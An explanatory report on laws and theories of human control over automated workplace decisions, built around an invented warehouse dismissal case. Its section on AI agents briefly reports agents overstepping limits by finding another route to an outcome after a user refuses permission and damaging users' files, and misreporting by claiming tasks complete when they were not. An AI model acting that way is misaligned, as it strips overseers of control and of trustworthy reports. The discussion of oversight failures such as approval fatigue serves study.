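# Human control over automated decisions at work: disclosure, accountability and enforcement

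## What is the human-in-control principle, and which laws carry it?

The human-in-control principle requires that people, not software, hold effective power over decisions made with AI and answer for them. At work, it concerns decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal. European employers and trade unions used the phrase in a joint agreement in 2020. The EU, California and Colorado have written versions of it into law, some before that agreement and some after, mostly under other names.

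The human-in-control principle has to deal with cases like this invented one. A warehouse company buys a program from a software firm. The program reads workers' handheld scanners, counts the items each worker picks per hour and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100. When someone's score stays below 60 for three weeks, the program shows a manager the worker's name and a recommendation to dismiss, which the manager can accept or reject. The program recommends dismissing a woman who has worked there for six years. During those three weeks, her team leader had moved her to the aisle with the heaviest goods, but the program has no record of the move.

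The software firm here is the supplier and the warehouse company is the employer. The corresponding terms are "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, and "developer" and "deployer" in Colorado's law. A labour platform, such as a food-delivery app, also counts as an employer where a law covers it. In California's new law, SB 947, the definition of an employer includes labour contractors and anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions through an agent (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If the woman worked at the warehouse through a temp agency, both companies could be her employer.

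If the program had cancelled her shifts and sent the dismissal letter by itself, that would have been an automated decision, meaning one that software makes with no human involvement that could change the result. Here the program only advises and a manager decides, which is decision support. Real cases often fall between the two. A manager with forty names on the screen and ten minutes before a meeting may accept them all, so that the score in effect determines the outcome even though a person formally decides. Several laws therefore extend the term "automated" to decisions that software strongly influences. California's definition covers systems whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion. Colorado's, according to the official summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers output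 that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The warehouse program fits both definitions. California's excludes a plain database, so a manager who drew her own conclusion from the raw pick counts would not be using an automated decision system.

The program is also a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, with or without AI. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), similarly defines it as software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers used to do. The warehouse score may be just a division and a threshold, so a statute that covers only AI could miss it.

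### Where the phrase comes from

In June 2020 the European "social partners" (the EU's term for the federations that represent employers and unions) signed a Framework Agreement on Digitalisation (European Social Partners, 2020). Its third chapter is titled "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and guaranteeing the human in control principle". BusinessEurope, SMEunited (smaller firms) and CEEP (public-service employers, now SGI Europe) signed for employers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed for workers, with a liaison committee for professional and managerial staff. The negotiations ran from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022).

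The one-page chapter's central demand is that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace", and it lists measures to consider. Employers should deploy AI in line with the human in control principle. They should prevent harm, with a risk assessment covering physical and psychological safety, confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue. Workers and groups should be free from unfair bias. The systems should be transparent and explicable, to a degree that depends on the context and the severity of the consequences, and someone should check their output for errors. The signatories don't define the principle. They leave open who the human is, what that person has to know, and whether control means a veto over each decision or being in charge of the system as a whole.

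The passage that would help the woman in the warehouse most is in the next chapter, on dignity and surveillance. Where employers use AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, the signatories want information provided to ensure transparency. A worker affected by such a decision can ask for a person to step in, challenge the outcome, or both, and the AI's results can be tested.

None of this gives her a claim in court. Under Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European federations can jointly ask for a Council decision that turns their agreement into EU law, or rely on their members to carry it out. This agreement is "autonomous", meaning that it relies on the members, who undertook to promote and implement measures, "where necessary", through national bargaining practice within three years, by June 2023. The follow-up consisted of yearly progress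 tables and a full report in the fourth year, with "joint actions" in countries where nothing had happened. The text changes a workplace only when a national, sectoral or company agreement takes it up.

Unions read the agreement strongly. ETUC's guide calls implementation binding on all member organisations of the signatories. That fairly describes what the federations promised one another, but a worker could not enforce it against an individual company. Under fairness, the guide also lists a "right to have a human make a decision", which the agreement does not contain. A worker who can request human intervention may get it only after the software has produced its result, whereas a right to a human decision would mean that the software's result never stood alone. The guide also moves the passage on contesting dismissals from the surveillance section to the human-in-control section.

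ETUC says the employers' key priority was the partnership process, a five-stage cycle in which management and workers' representatives explore a technology, map its effects, agree a strategy, adopt measures and review them. Several clauses of the signed text are consistent with this account. Changes to work organisation should respect "employers' prerogatives", firms may tailor the process to their size and sector, and the federations' members are to avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies. On this reading, the agreement is mainly a method for introducing technology by consent, and human control is one of the topics it covers. This reading is inferred from the text and from ETUC's recollection, so it deserves less weight than a statement by the employers themselves.

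### The reasons for the principle

One reason for human control is that software makes mistakes that a person can notice. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 947, argued that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", and his office pointed to monitoring products that had led to mistaken firings, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). In the warehouse, the manager could ask the team leader why the score fell and learn about the heavy aisle. But managers make mistakes too, and some of the appeal of algorithmic management is the hope that it removes human bias. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey in which American managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or a net increase. The risk of software error therefore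 justifies human control only where the reviewer has information or judgement that the score lacks.

Dignity is a reason for human control even when the automated score is right. The European Social Partners warned that AI surveillance risks compromising human dignity, particularly where it monitors individuals. On this view, an employer considering a dismissal owes the worker a decision by a person who can listen to her, whatever the outcome. The concern starts well before dismissal. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, found in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that employees in already strained jobs whose performance is monitored by a program more often report exhaustion and conflict between work and family. These survey results cannot prove that monitoring is the cause. If it is, a manager's approval of the dismissal comes too late to prevent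 that harm.

Someone also needs to answer for a wrong decision. If the manager can point to the score and the supplier can reply that its program only made a recommendation, the worker has nobody to argue with. Among managers whose firms use such tools, the OECD found that the most common concern was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), just ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic (27%). In Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour-law scholars Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano argue that employers must remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplies the software, and that vendors must remain accountable for flawed systems. Naming a responsible person can support this, but it can also let the company pass the blame to a junior manager who had no means of checking the score.

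### How common such systems are

The OECD survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and asked about fifteen kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one, compared with 40% in Japan. The four European countries averaged 79%, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. American firms also use more of these tools, with over three-quarters of US managers reporting ten or more.

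The OECD attributes these high rates to its broad definition, which includes software that merely collects data on workers, so an electronic record of working time can be enough to count. Tools like the warehouse program are less common. About 90% of firms in the United States use tools that evaluate workers, compared with 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of firms use tools that sanction poor performance, the closest match to a recommendation to dismiss, while 23% use tools that reward good performance.

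Employees report much less algorithmic management than managers do. In Eurofound's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one set their working hours. The two surveys are hard to compare because the OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has a single tool, even one that affects few of its staff, while Eurofound counted only employees who knew that a program was doing one of these three things. The employee figures are the better guide to how many people are subject to these systems, though they will miss workers whose employers never told them. Eurofound found algorithmic management most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage, which includes warehousing.

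The newest figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, which published it on 14 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reported that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms surveyed already use AI or algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way, and another 21% plan to. The 42% covers very different uses, some of which, such as customer service chatbots, don't involve managing workers. Customer service was the most common use, at 47% of users, while 36% of users, or roughly 15% of all firms surveyed, monitored performance and productivity.

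RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) gives the survey's definition, which includes both tools that take decisions and tools that leave the final decision to people. According to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, 90% of companies said people take the decisions and only 2% use fully automated systems. A law that covered only decisions made without human involvement would miss nearly all of these companies' use of such tools. The 90% figure is self-reported, and a company whose managers accept every recommendation could honestly give the same answer. Almost half (49%) said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

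### The main instruments

Three EU laws are relevant to the warehouse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has safeguards for personal data and certain automated decisions, the AI Act classes some systems for managing workers as high-risk, and the Platform Work Directive regulates algorithmic management on labour platforms. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in Social Europe that none of them covers every tool in an ordinary job. The directive covers only platform work, and the AI Act excludes systems outside its definition of AI. An employer can also comply with the GDPR and still set targets that nobody can reach. All of these gaps could affect the woman in the warehouse if her score came from simple arithmetic and a manager signed the letter. The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, and at the end of November 2026 Executive Vice-President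 Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December.

Outside the EU, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has adopted Convention 193 on platform work, which binds only states that ratify it. In the US, California's SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal in private and public employment. ITPro reported that its sponsors dropped protections for gig workers before it passed. Colorado's SB 26-189 also covers hiring and pay, because it regulates decisions about individuals in employment and several other fields, including housing, lending and insurance. In early December 2026, neither state law yet applied to employers.

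| Instrument | Who is covered | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | People whose personal data an organisation processes, including workers and applicants | 27 April 2016 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act (EU) | Suppliers of AI systems and the organisations that use them, including employers | 13 June 2024 | In stages from 2 February 2025; original date for employment systems 2 August 2026, since postponed |
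| Platform Work Directive (EU) | People who work through digital labour platforms | 23 October 2024 | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) |
| ILO Convention 193 | Platform workers in states that ratify it | June 2026 | Not yet in force; takes effect twelve months after two states ratify |
| California SB 947 | Employees of private and public employers | 30 September 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Individuals facing decisions on employment and other listed matters; suppliers and employers | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

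## What makes a person's control over a decision real?

The 2020 agreement left open whether human control means a veto over each decision or authority over the whole system. Engineers and lawyers usually distinguish three positions. A person is in the loop when each decision needs her approval, as when the warehouse program cannot send a dismissal letter until a manager accepts its recommendation. She is on the loop when the program acts by itself while she monitors it and can step in, as the manager would be if the program sent the letter after 48 hours unless she objected. People are in command when they decide whether the company uses the program, for what purpose and with which settings. The directors who bought the program are in command of it, and a works council with the power to refuse it would share that command.

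These labels describe a person's place in the process but not whether that person can do anything useful there. The woman with the low score needed a manager who would have stopped a mistaken dismissal, but a manager can be in the loop under the company's procedure without being able to stop one.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of the loop with a causal test of what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision would be made, her involvement is constitutive and she works as a gate. If the decision would be made anyway but she could prevent or change it, her involvement is corrective and she works as a switch. A single software setting can separate the two. On a standard scale of automation, the computer at level 5 acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The difference affects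 the worker when the manager is ill or busy, because the letter still goes out if the manager is a switch but not if the manager is a gate.

A person can be a gate and provide no oversight, because a mandatory sign-off still counts as a gate when it has become pure routine. Baum and Laux therefore define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene in order to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems on its face to require a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which a well-prepared switch could supply better than a manager who clicks through her queue.

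Whether a switch gives a person real control depends partly on when she can use it. Someone who checks last month's dismissals can correct the program for next month, but not in time to help the people already dismissed. If the company holds all dismissal letters until a Friday review, the reviewer can still act before any decision takes effect. A person can also intervene beforehand, for instance by ruling that the program must ignore weeks spent in the heavy aisle. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, and it is close to being in command.

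A manager who has to approve cases to get through her day is part of the process she is supposed to check. One remedy is to add overseers at other levels. The framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns and compliance oversight of legal duties. In the warehouse, an analyst who looked at six months of scores might notice that low scores cluster in a single aisle, a pattern that a manager reviewing one file could not see.

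### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in 2018. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates. The first, tracking, requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

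The warehouse program fails the tracking test, since it would have recommended dismissing the woman whether heavy goods slowed her down or she spent the shift on her phone. If the manager rings the team leader and then rejects the recommendation, the program and the manager together do track the reason. Tracking doesn't require a person at every decision, since a program that adjusted its scores for weight would respond to this reason on its own. Tracing fails if neither the manager nor the supplier's engineer both understands the system and can answer for the result. The manager may not know how the program computes the score, while the engineer knows this but has never heard of the heavy aisle and has no say over dismissals.

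This account is weakest on the question of whose reasons should count. A program that picked out whoever was cheapest to dismiss would track one of the employer's reasons perfectly. Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher, answers that the system must respond to reasons that really count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. That excludes the dismissal program, but such reasons may apply to anybody, which would leave it unclear whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons depend on people's roles, so a manager has duties to her staff because she is their manager. Employers and workers disagree about what those duties are, so this reply only partly settles the question at work.

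### Six practical conditions

The practical conditions follow from asking what the manager would need in order to stop the mistaken dismissal.

She needs information that the score leaves out. The raw pick counts would show her that the woman slowed down from a particular Monday, and the team leader could tell her why.

The manager needs competence, meaning enough knowledge of the program to see that the move matters. If she believes the score already accounts for weight, she will accept the recommendation even after hearing about the heavy aisle.

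The company must give her the authority to reject a recommendation without first asking whoever set the target.

She needs time. If the call to the team leader takes ten minutes and she has two, she will not make it.

A manager has authority if the rules allow her to reject a program's recommendation to dismiss a worker, but she also needs causal power, which means her rejection must change what happens to the worker. If the program stops offering shifts to anyone it has flagged, the worker loses wages while the manager is still reading the file. If it returns every rejected case to the queue each Monday until someone accepts the recommendation, the rejection only delays the dismissal.

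The company must also not penalise a manager for overriding an automated decision, because she will avoid doing so if she expects a bad appraisal for it.

If any one of the six conditions is missing, the mistaken dismissal will normally go through. Meeting all six doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a manager who wants the woman gone will gladly accept the mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers this point in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks for the people affected. The list above splits up agency because a reviewer can have every formal power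 and still be short of time or afraid of the consequences.

The supervisor's paper, TechDispatch, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight and recommends ways to improve it. One assumption is that software will hand unusual cases to a person. The warehouse program cannot recognise the case as unusual because it has no record of the move to the heavy aisle. Another is that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. Where reviewers lean heavily on recommendations, the supervisor advises organisations to treat the system as if it decided alone and to oversee it accordingly. The paper also lists using human oversight to justify a defective system as a mistake. TechDispatch does not interpret the law, and its evidence is a collection of cases from medicine, aviation, policing and welfare, which show how oversight fails but not how often it fails at work.

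### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five things that the overseers must be able to do (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

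| Condition | Closest wording in the Act | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 14(4)(a): understand the system's capacities and limitations; 14(4)(c): interpret its output correctly | Whether the reviewer sees the data on the individual worker |
| Competence | 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias; 26(2): competence and training | How much training is enough |
| Authority | 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse the output; 26(2): authority | Whether she needs a superior's consent |
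| Time | None; 26(2) "support" could include it | How many cases one reviewer may handle |
| Causal power | 14(4)(d), and 14(4)(e): interrupt or stop the system | Whether each decision has to wait for a person |
| No penalty for overriding | None; 26(2) "authority" and "support" could include it | Whether the employer may count overrides against her |

The Act is thus strongest on what the software must permit and weakest on the reviewer's working conditions. Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the supplier indicates. The supplier could still limit workload, because Article 14(3) lets suppliers specify measures for the employer to implement and Article 26(1) obliges employers to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions capped the number of cases per reviewer per hour, an employer who ignored the cap would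 arguably breach Article 26. But a supplier that wants to sell a time-saving product has little reason to include such a cap.

Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, and a person can be aware of a bias and still act on it. Article 14(5) does set one firm rule, that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but there is no equivalent for dismissals.

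Employers cannot avoid these duties by adding a manager to the process. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the high-risk requirements to future guidance. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment begin on 2 December 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*.

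### Three hard cases

A manager who clicks "approve" 300 times in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds per case. She is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because nothing happens without her click. Whether she controls anything depends on what she is approving. Ninety-six seconds may be plenty for a shift swap, but it leaves too little time for the phone call that would uncover a mistake in a written warning. Her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she has control. TechDispatch cites an audit of a Spanish program for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that the officers had stopped thinking, or that the program was usually right.

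A better test of a reviewer's control is whether she would notice a bad recommendation. Airports test their screeners with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. An employer could similarly plant mistaken recommendations in the review queue, provided that none of them could take effect. It could also have two managers judge serious cases separately, or reduce the workload by having people review only a sample of decisions. The supervisor warns that reviewers who sample look at decisions after the event, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check.

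In another hard case, the reviewer is allowed to override the system but her employer marks her down for doing so. Something close to this happened in Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

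The penalty for overriding a recommendation can be as subtle as a dashboard that shows each manager's override rate, or a form that lets her accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to reject it. Employers have a legitimate interest in checking overrides, since a manager might use them to protect her friends. They can do so by reading her reasons rather than counting her rejections, and by asking for reasons when she accepts a recommendation too.

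The remaining case is a reviewer who sees the score but not the data behind it. Baum and Laux's second distinction is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A team leader who has worked beside the woman for six years could have, and the score adds to what the leader already knows. A regional manager who knows the staff only through dashboards could not, because her idea of who works well comes from the scores she is supposed to check. The difference is a matter of degree, and a person's position can shift with long use of a system.

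Showing the regional manager the pick counts would be of limited help, because they come from the same scanners and contain nothing about weight. She needs evidence from outside the system, which here means talking to somebody in the warehouse. An explanation of how the program reached its score may not help her either. The supervisor warns that explanations can create false confidence, and in some experiments they made reviewers more likely to follow wrong recommendations. One easy precaution is to have her record her own assessment before she sees the score.

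### Agents and oversight in advance

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a long series of actions, such as searching files and sending messages, with little supervision. If the warehouse hands its shift planning to an agent that makes about 300 changes a day, a manager who must approve each change is back at 300 clicks a day, and the company has lost its reason for using the agent.

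Much of the evidence on this problem comes from software and personal assistants, not personnel decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Reports of damage cannot show how often approval works, but they do show why people give it up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and stop reading them, as a core vulnerability.

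The log of approvals is therefore poor evidence of control. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Agents also look for another way to get the same result when a user refuses permission, so refusing one action may not prevent the outcome. And if the agent writes the summary that the manager approves, she is in the position of the reviewer who sees only a score. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, a person in the loop helps only if she "can independently see into the loop".

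Checking the overall pattern afterwards also has a problem, which Baum and colleagues illustrate with an imagined agent that manages an academic's diary. The agent has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. The academic would never have agreed to that, and could not have seen it from any single refusal. A shift-planning agent could similarly give most of the late shifts to parents of small children through swaps that are each reasonable on their own.

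Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. The person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it must weigh, and when it must stop and hand over to a human. She then reviews the agent's actions, both singly and for patterns, revises the instructions and repeats the process. For this to work, the instructions must express reasons and exceptions, the agent's record must be clear enough to compare with them, and her revisions must reach the agent promptly. They argue that such oversight is compatible with Article 14, and match these requirements to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of its fourth paragraph. They match none to point (b), on automation bias, although a manager who skims the agent's reports once a week is as exposed to that bias as one who clicks to approve each decision.

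Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes systems with stable risks and clearly divided human roles, and that its oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their proposal. Documented instructions and regular inspections can satisfy an auditor without changing anything. Both take sustained attention, and the affected people can contest the results only if they have recognised standing and resources. The account also covers only a single person in charge, not an institution. At work the employer is usually a company, and the manager who writes the instructions may be working to targets she didn't choose. Tests have found that some existing agents reported a task as complete when it wasn't, which would defeat inspection. Baum and colleagues conclude that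 organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot meet the requirements, but they leave open whether the Act requires this.

Experimental evidence also weighs against relying on advance rules alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules that told an agent which kinds of action to allow, which to ask about and which never to take. These rules blocked less overreach than requiring approval for each action did. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions. The experiment covered one simulated day, so it did not test the repeated revision that Baum and colleagues consider essential. The results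 suggest that people who write rules in advance tend to put off the hard choices and then make them badly when the agent asks.

When people oversee decisions only by setting rules in advance, an agent can apply even excellent rules without anyone considering an individual case, such as that of the woman in the heavy aisle. That may be acceptable for shift swaps. For dismissals, the agent should always be instructed to stop and hand the case to a person, for whom all six conditions must then hold.

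## When does data protection law treat a decision as automated?

A manager who meets all six conditions has real control over a dismissal. Article 22 of the GDPR applies a narrower test, which is whether software took the decision alone. If it did, and the decision is serious enough, the person concerned has "the right not to be subject to" it. A French statute of 1978 contained an early version of the rule, and the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended it to the other member states. The rule covers workers because employers process their personal data. It applies in the same way to borrowers and benefit claimants, and the leading judgment on it concerns a loan.

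### The wording of Article 22

According to the EU Court of Justice, the rule applies only when three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, so the result of a calculation can qualify, as can a formal act such as a letter. The GDPR does define "profiling", and the definition includes using software to evaluate a person's performance at work. The warehouse score is therefore profiling even if a spreadsheet could produce it, whereas laws that cover only AI might not apply to it.

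A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect. Under their joint guidelines, finalised in 2018, the national data protection authorities look at whether a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. A program that halved a worker's hours for three months would probably have a significant effect, but one that swapped a single shift probably would not.

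If the warehouse program sent dismissal letters by itself, all three conditions would hold, and the company would need one of three exceptions. The first is that the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist, but they expect the employer to show that no less intrusive method would work. A warehouse with forty names a week would struggle to do so. The second exception is a national or EU law that authorises the decision and contains its own safeguards. The third is explicit consent, but the person must give it freely, and regulators doubt that someone who fears for her job can do that.

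An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the worker have a person intervene, give her side and contest the result. If the decision rests on sensitive data, such as health records, the employer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A score that fell because of sick leave could fall under this stricter rule.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the "right" in Article 22 protects only people who invoke it. Regulators treated the article as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. This reading helps workers who never learn that a program decided their case.

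### Token reviewers, and the Uber and Ola drivers

Under the regulators' guidelines, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the program's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines cover three of the six conditions (authority, competence and information) but have little on time or on penalties for overriding the program. The regulators also expect organisations to record how far people were involved and at what stage.

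In 2020, four Uber drivers asked the Amsterdam courts to apply a similar test. Uber's systems had flagged them for suspected fraud, and the company had closed their accounts. The drivers argued that software had in substance dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist risk team investigated such signals and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted Uber's argument in March 2021.

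In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to prove meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome, according to the news site netzpolitik.org in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). The court considered the intervention little more than symbolic. Having a second person sign off did not help Uber, because it could not show what either person had looked at. The case shows the value of putting the burden of proof on the company, since the drivers could not have known what happened inside the risk team.

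Six other Uber drivers had asked for their personal data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. A parallel case concerned Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The court largely sided with the drivers and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. For Ola, this included a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. In the Uber case, the court accepted that automated matching and pricing could affect drivers significantly, because their income depends on both. Article 22 can therefore apply to decisions about day-to-day work as well as decisions to end it.

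In October 2023 a lower Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained the decisions to two of the drivers, and held that it owed €584,000 in penalties.

### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt by comparing her with people who have similar characteristics, and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which sent the question to the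 Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were mainly concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Their ruling placed the duties on SCHUFA, which had the information. They left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law on credit scoring was a valid exception.

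The closest parallel at work is a firm that tests or interviews applicants by computer and sells employers a suitability score for each one. If employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score, the testing firm is making automated decisions and needs its own exception. It often has no contract with the applicant, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how to process the data. The firm could therefore argue that the job contract with the employer is enough. The Court has not settled that point for recruitment.

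Unlike in SCHUFA, the warehouse company runs the program on its own workers' data and the supplier only provides the software, so the ruling doesn't make the supplier a decision-maker. It may still affect the employer. If a manager draws strongly on the score, the score may already be the decision, whatever she does afterwards. The Court's worry about a gap in protection is weaker here, since one company holds both the score and the dismissal file. But Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the broader view two weeks after SCHUFA, in a case about a program the country's public employment service had developed to calculate jobseekers' chances on the labour market and sort them into groups for support. Although advisers had the last word, the judges held that Article 22 could apply to the calculation if it was decisive for the sorting, and sent the case back.

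The Court of Justice ruled on automated credit checks again in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judgment mostly concerns the explanation a person can demand. The Court did not clarify how strongly a decision must draw on a credit score for the scoring itself to count as an automated decision.

The omission matters because SCHUFA and the regulators' guidelines can lead to different results. The test in SCHUFA is how far the score determines the outcome, while the test in the guidelines is the quality of the human review. Suppose the warehouse manager rings the team leader in every case, takes her time and still accepts 95% of the recommendations because the program is usually right. Under the guidelines, she has taken the decisions herself. A judge who looked only at the figures might conclude that the company draws strongly on the score. The better reading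 is probably that a genuinely checked score does not count as an automated decision, since otherwise a careful manager's review would have no legal effect whenever the program was accurate. No EU judgment has confirmed this for scores inside a company.

### What an employer gains from a nominal reviewer

An employer can try to avoid Article 22 by keeping the program and adding a manager who clicks through forty names in ten minutes, which costs the company almost nothing. If the arrangement holds up, the company needs no exception and owes the worker none of the safeguards. Until someone challenges it, the company can deny workers the chance to state their case, which an openly automated employer would have to offer.

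The substance test that Uber failed answers this objection well in court, where judges can ask for logs and job descriptions and count a company's failure to answer against it. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. But a worker first has to suspect that the manager only signed off on the decision, and a dismissal letter with a person's name on it gives her little reason to. The Uber drivers needed more than two years and an appeal to establish that the human review in their cases lacked substance.

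The test also sets no numerical limits on a reviewer's caseload or approval rate, so an employer acting in good faith can't be sure it has done enough, and one acting in bad faith can write a procedure that looks thorough but isn't.

Even if courts applied the test perfectly, Article 22 would not apply once a manager's review was meaningful, however much the score influenced her. If she reads the file on the woman in the heavy aisle, misses the move and approves the dismissal, the woman has no right under Article 22 to another review. She keeps her other data rights, such as access and correction, and any rights she has under employment law. Some newer laws have wider triggers, for instance whether an employer "primarily relies" on the output. *Everywhere at Once*, a labour-law analysis from Wolters Kluwer, questions whether anyone should have expected the GDPR and the AI Act, which it describes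 as rooted in consumer protection, to offer workers robust protection.

### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent in June 2025, replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

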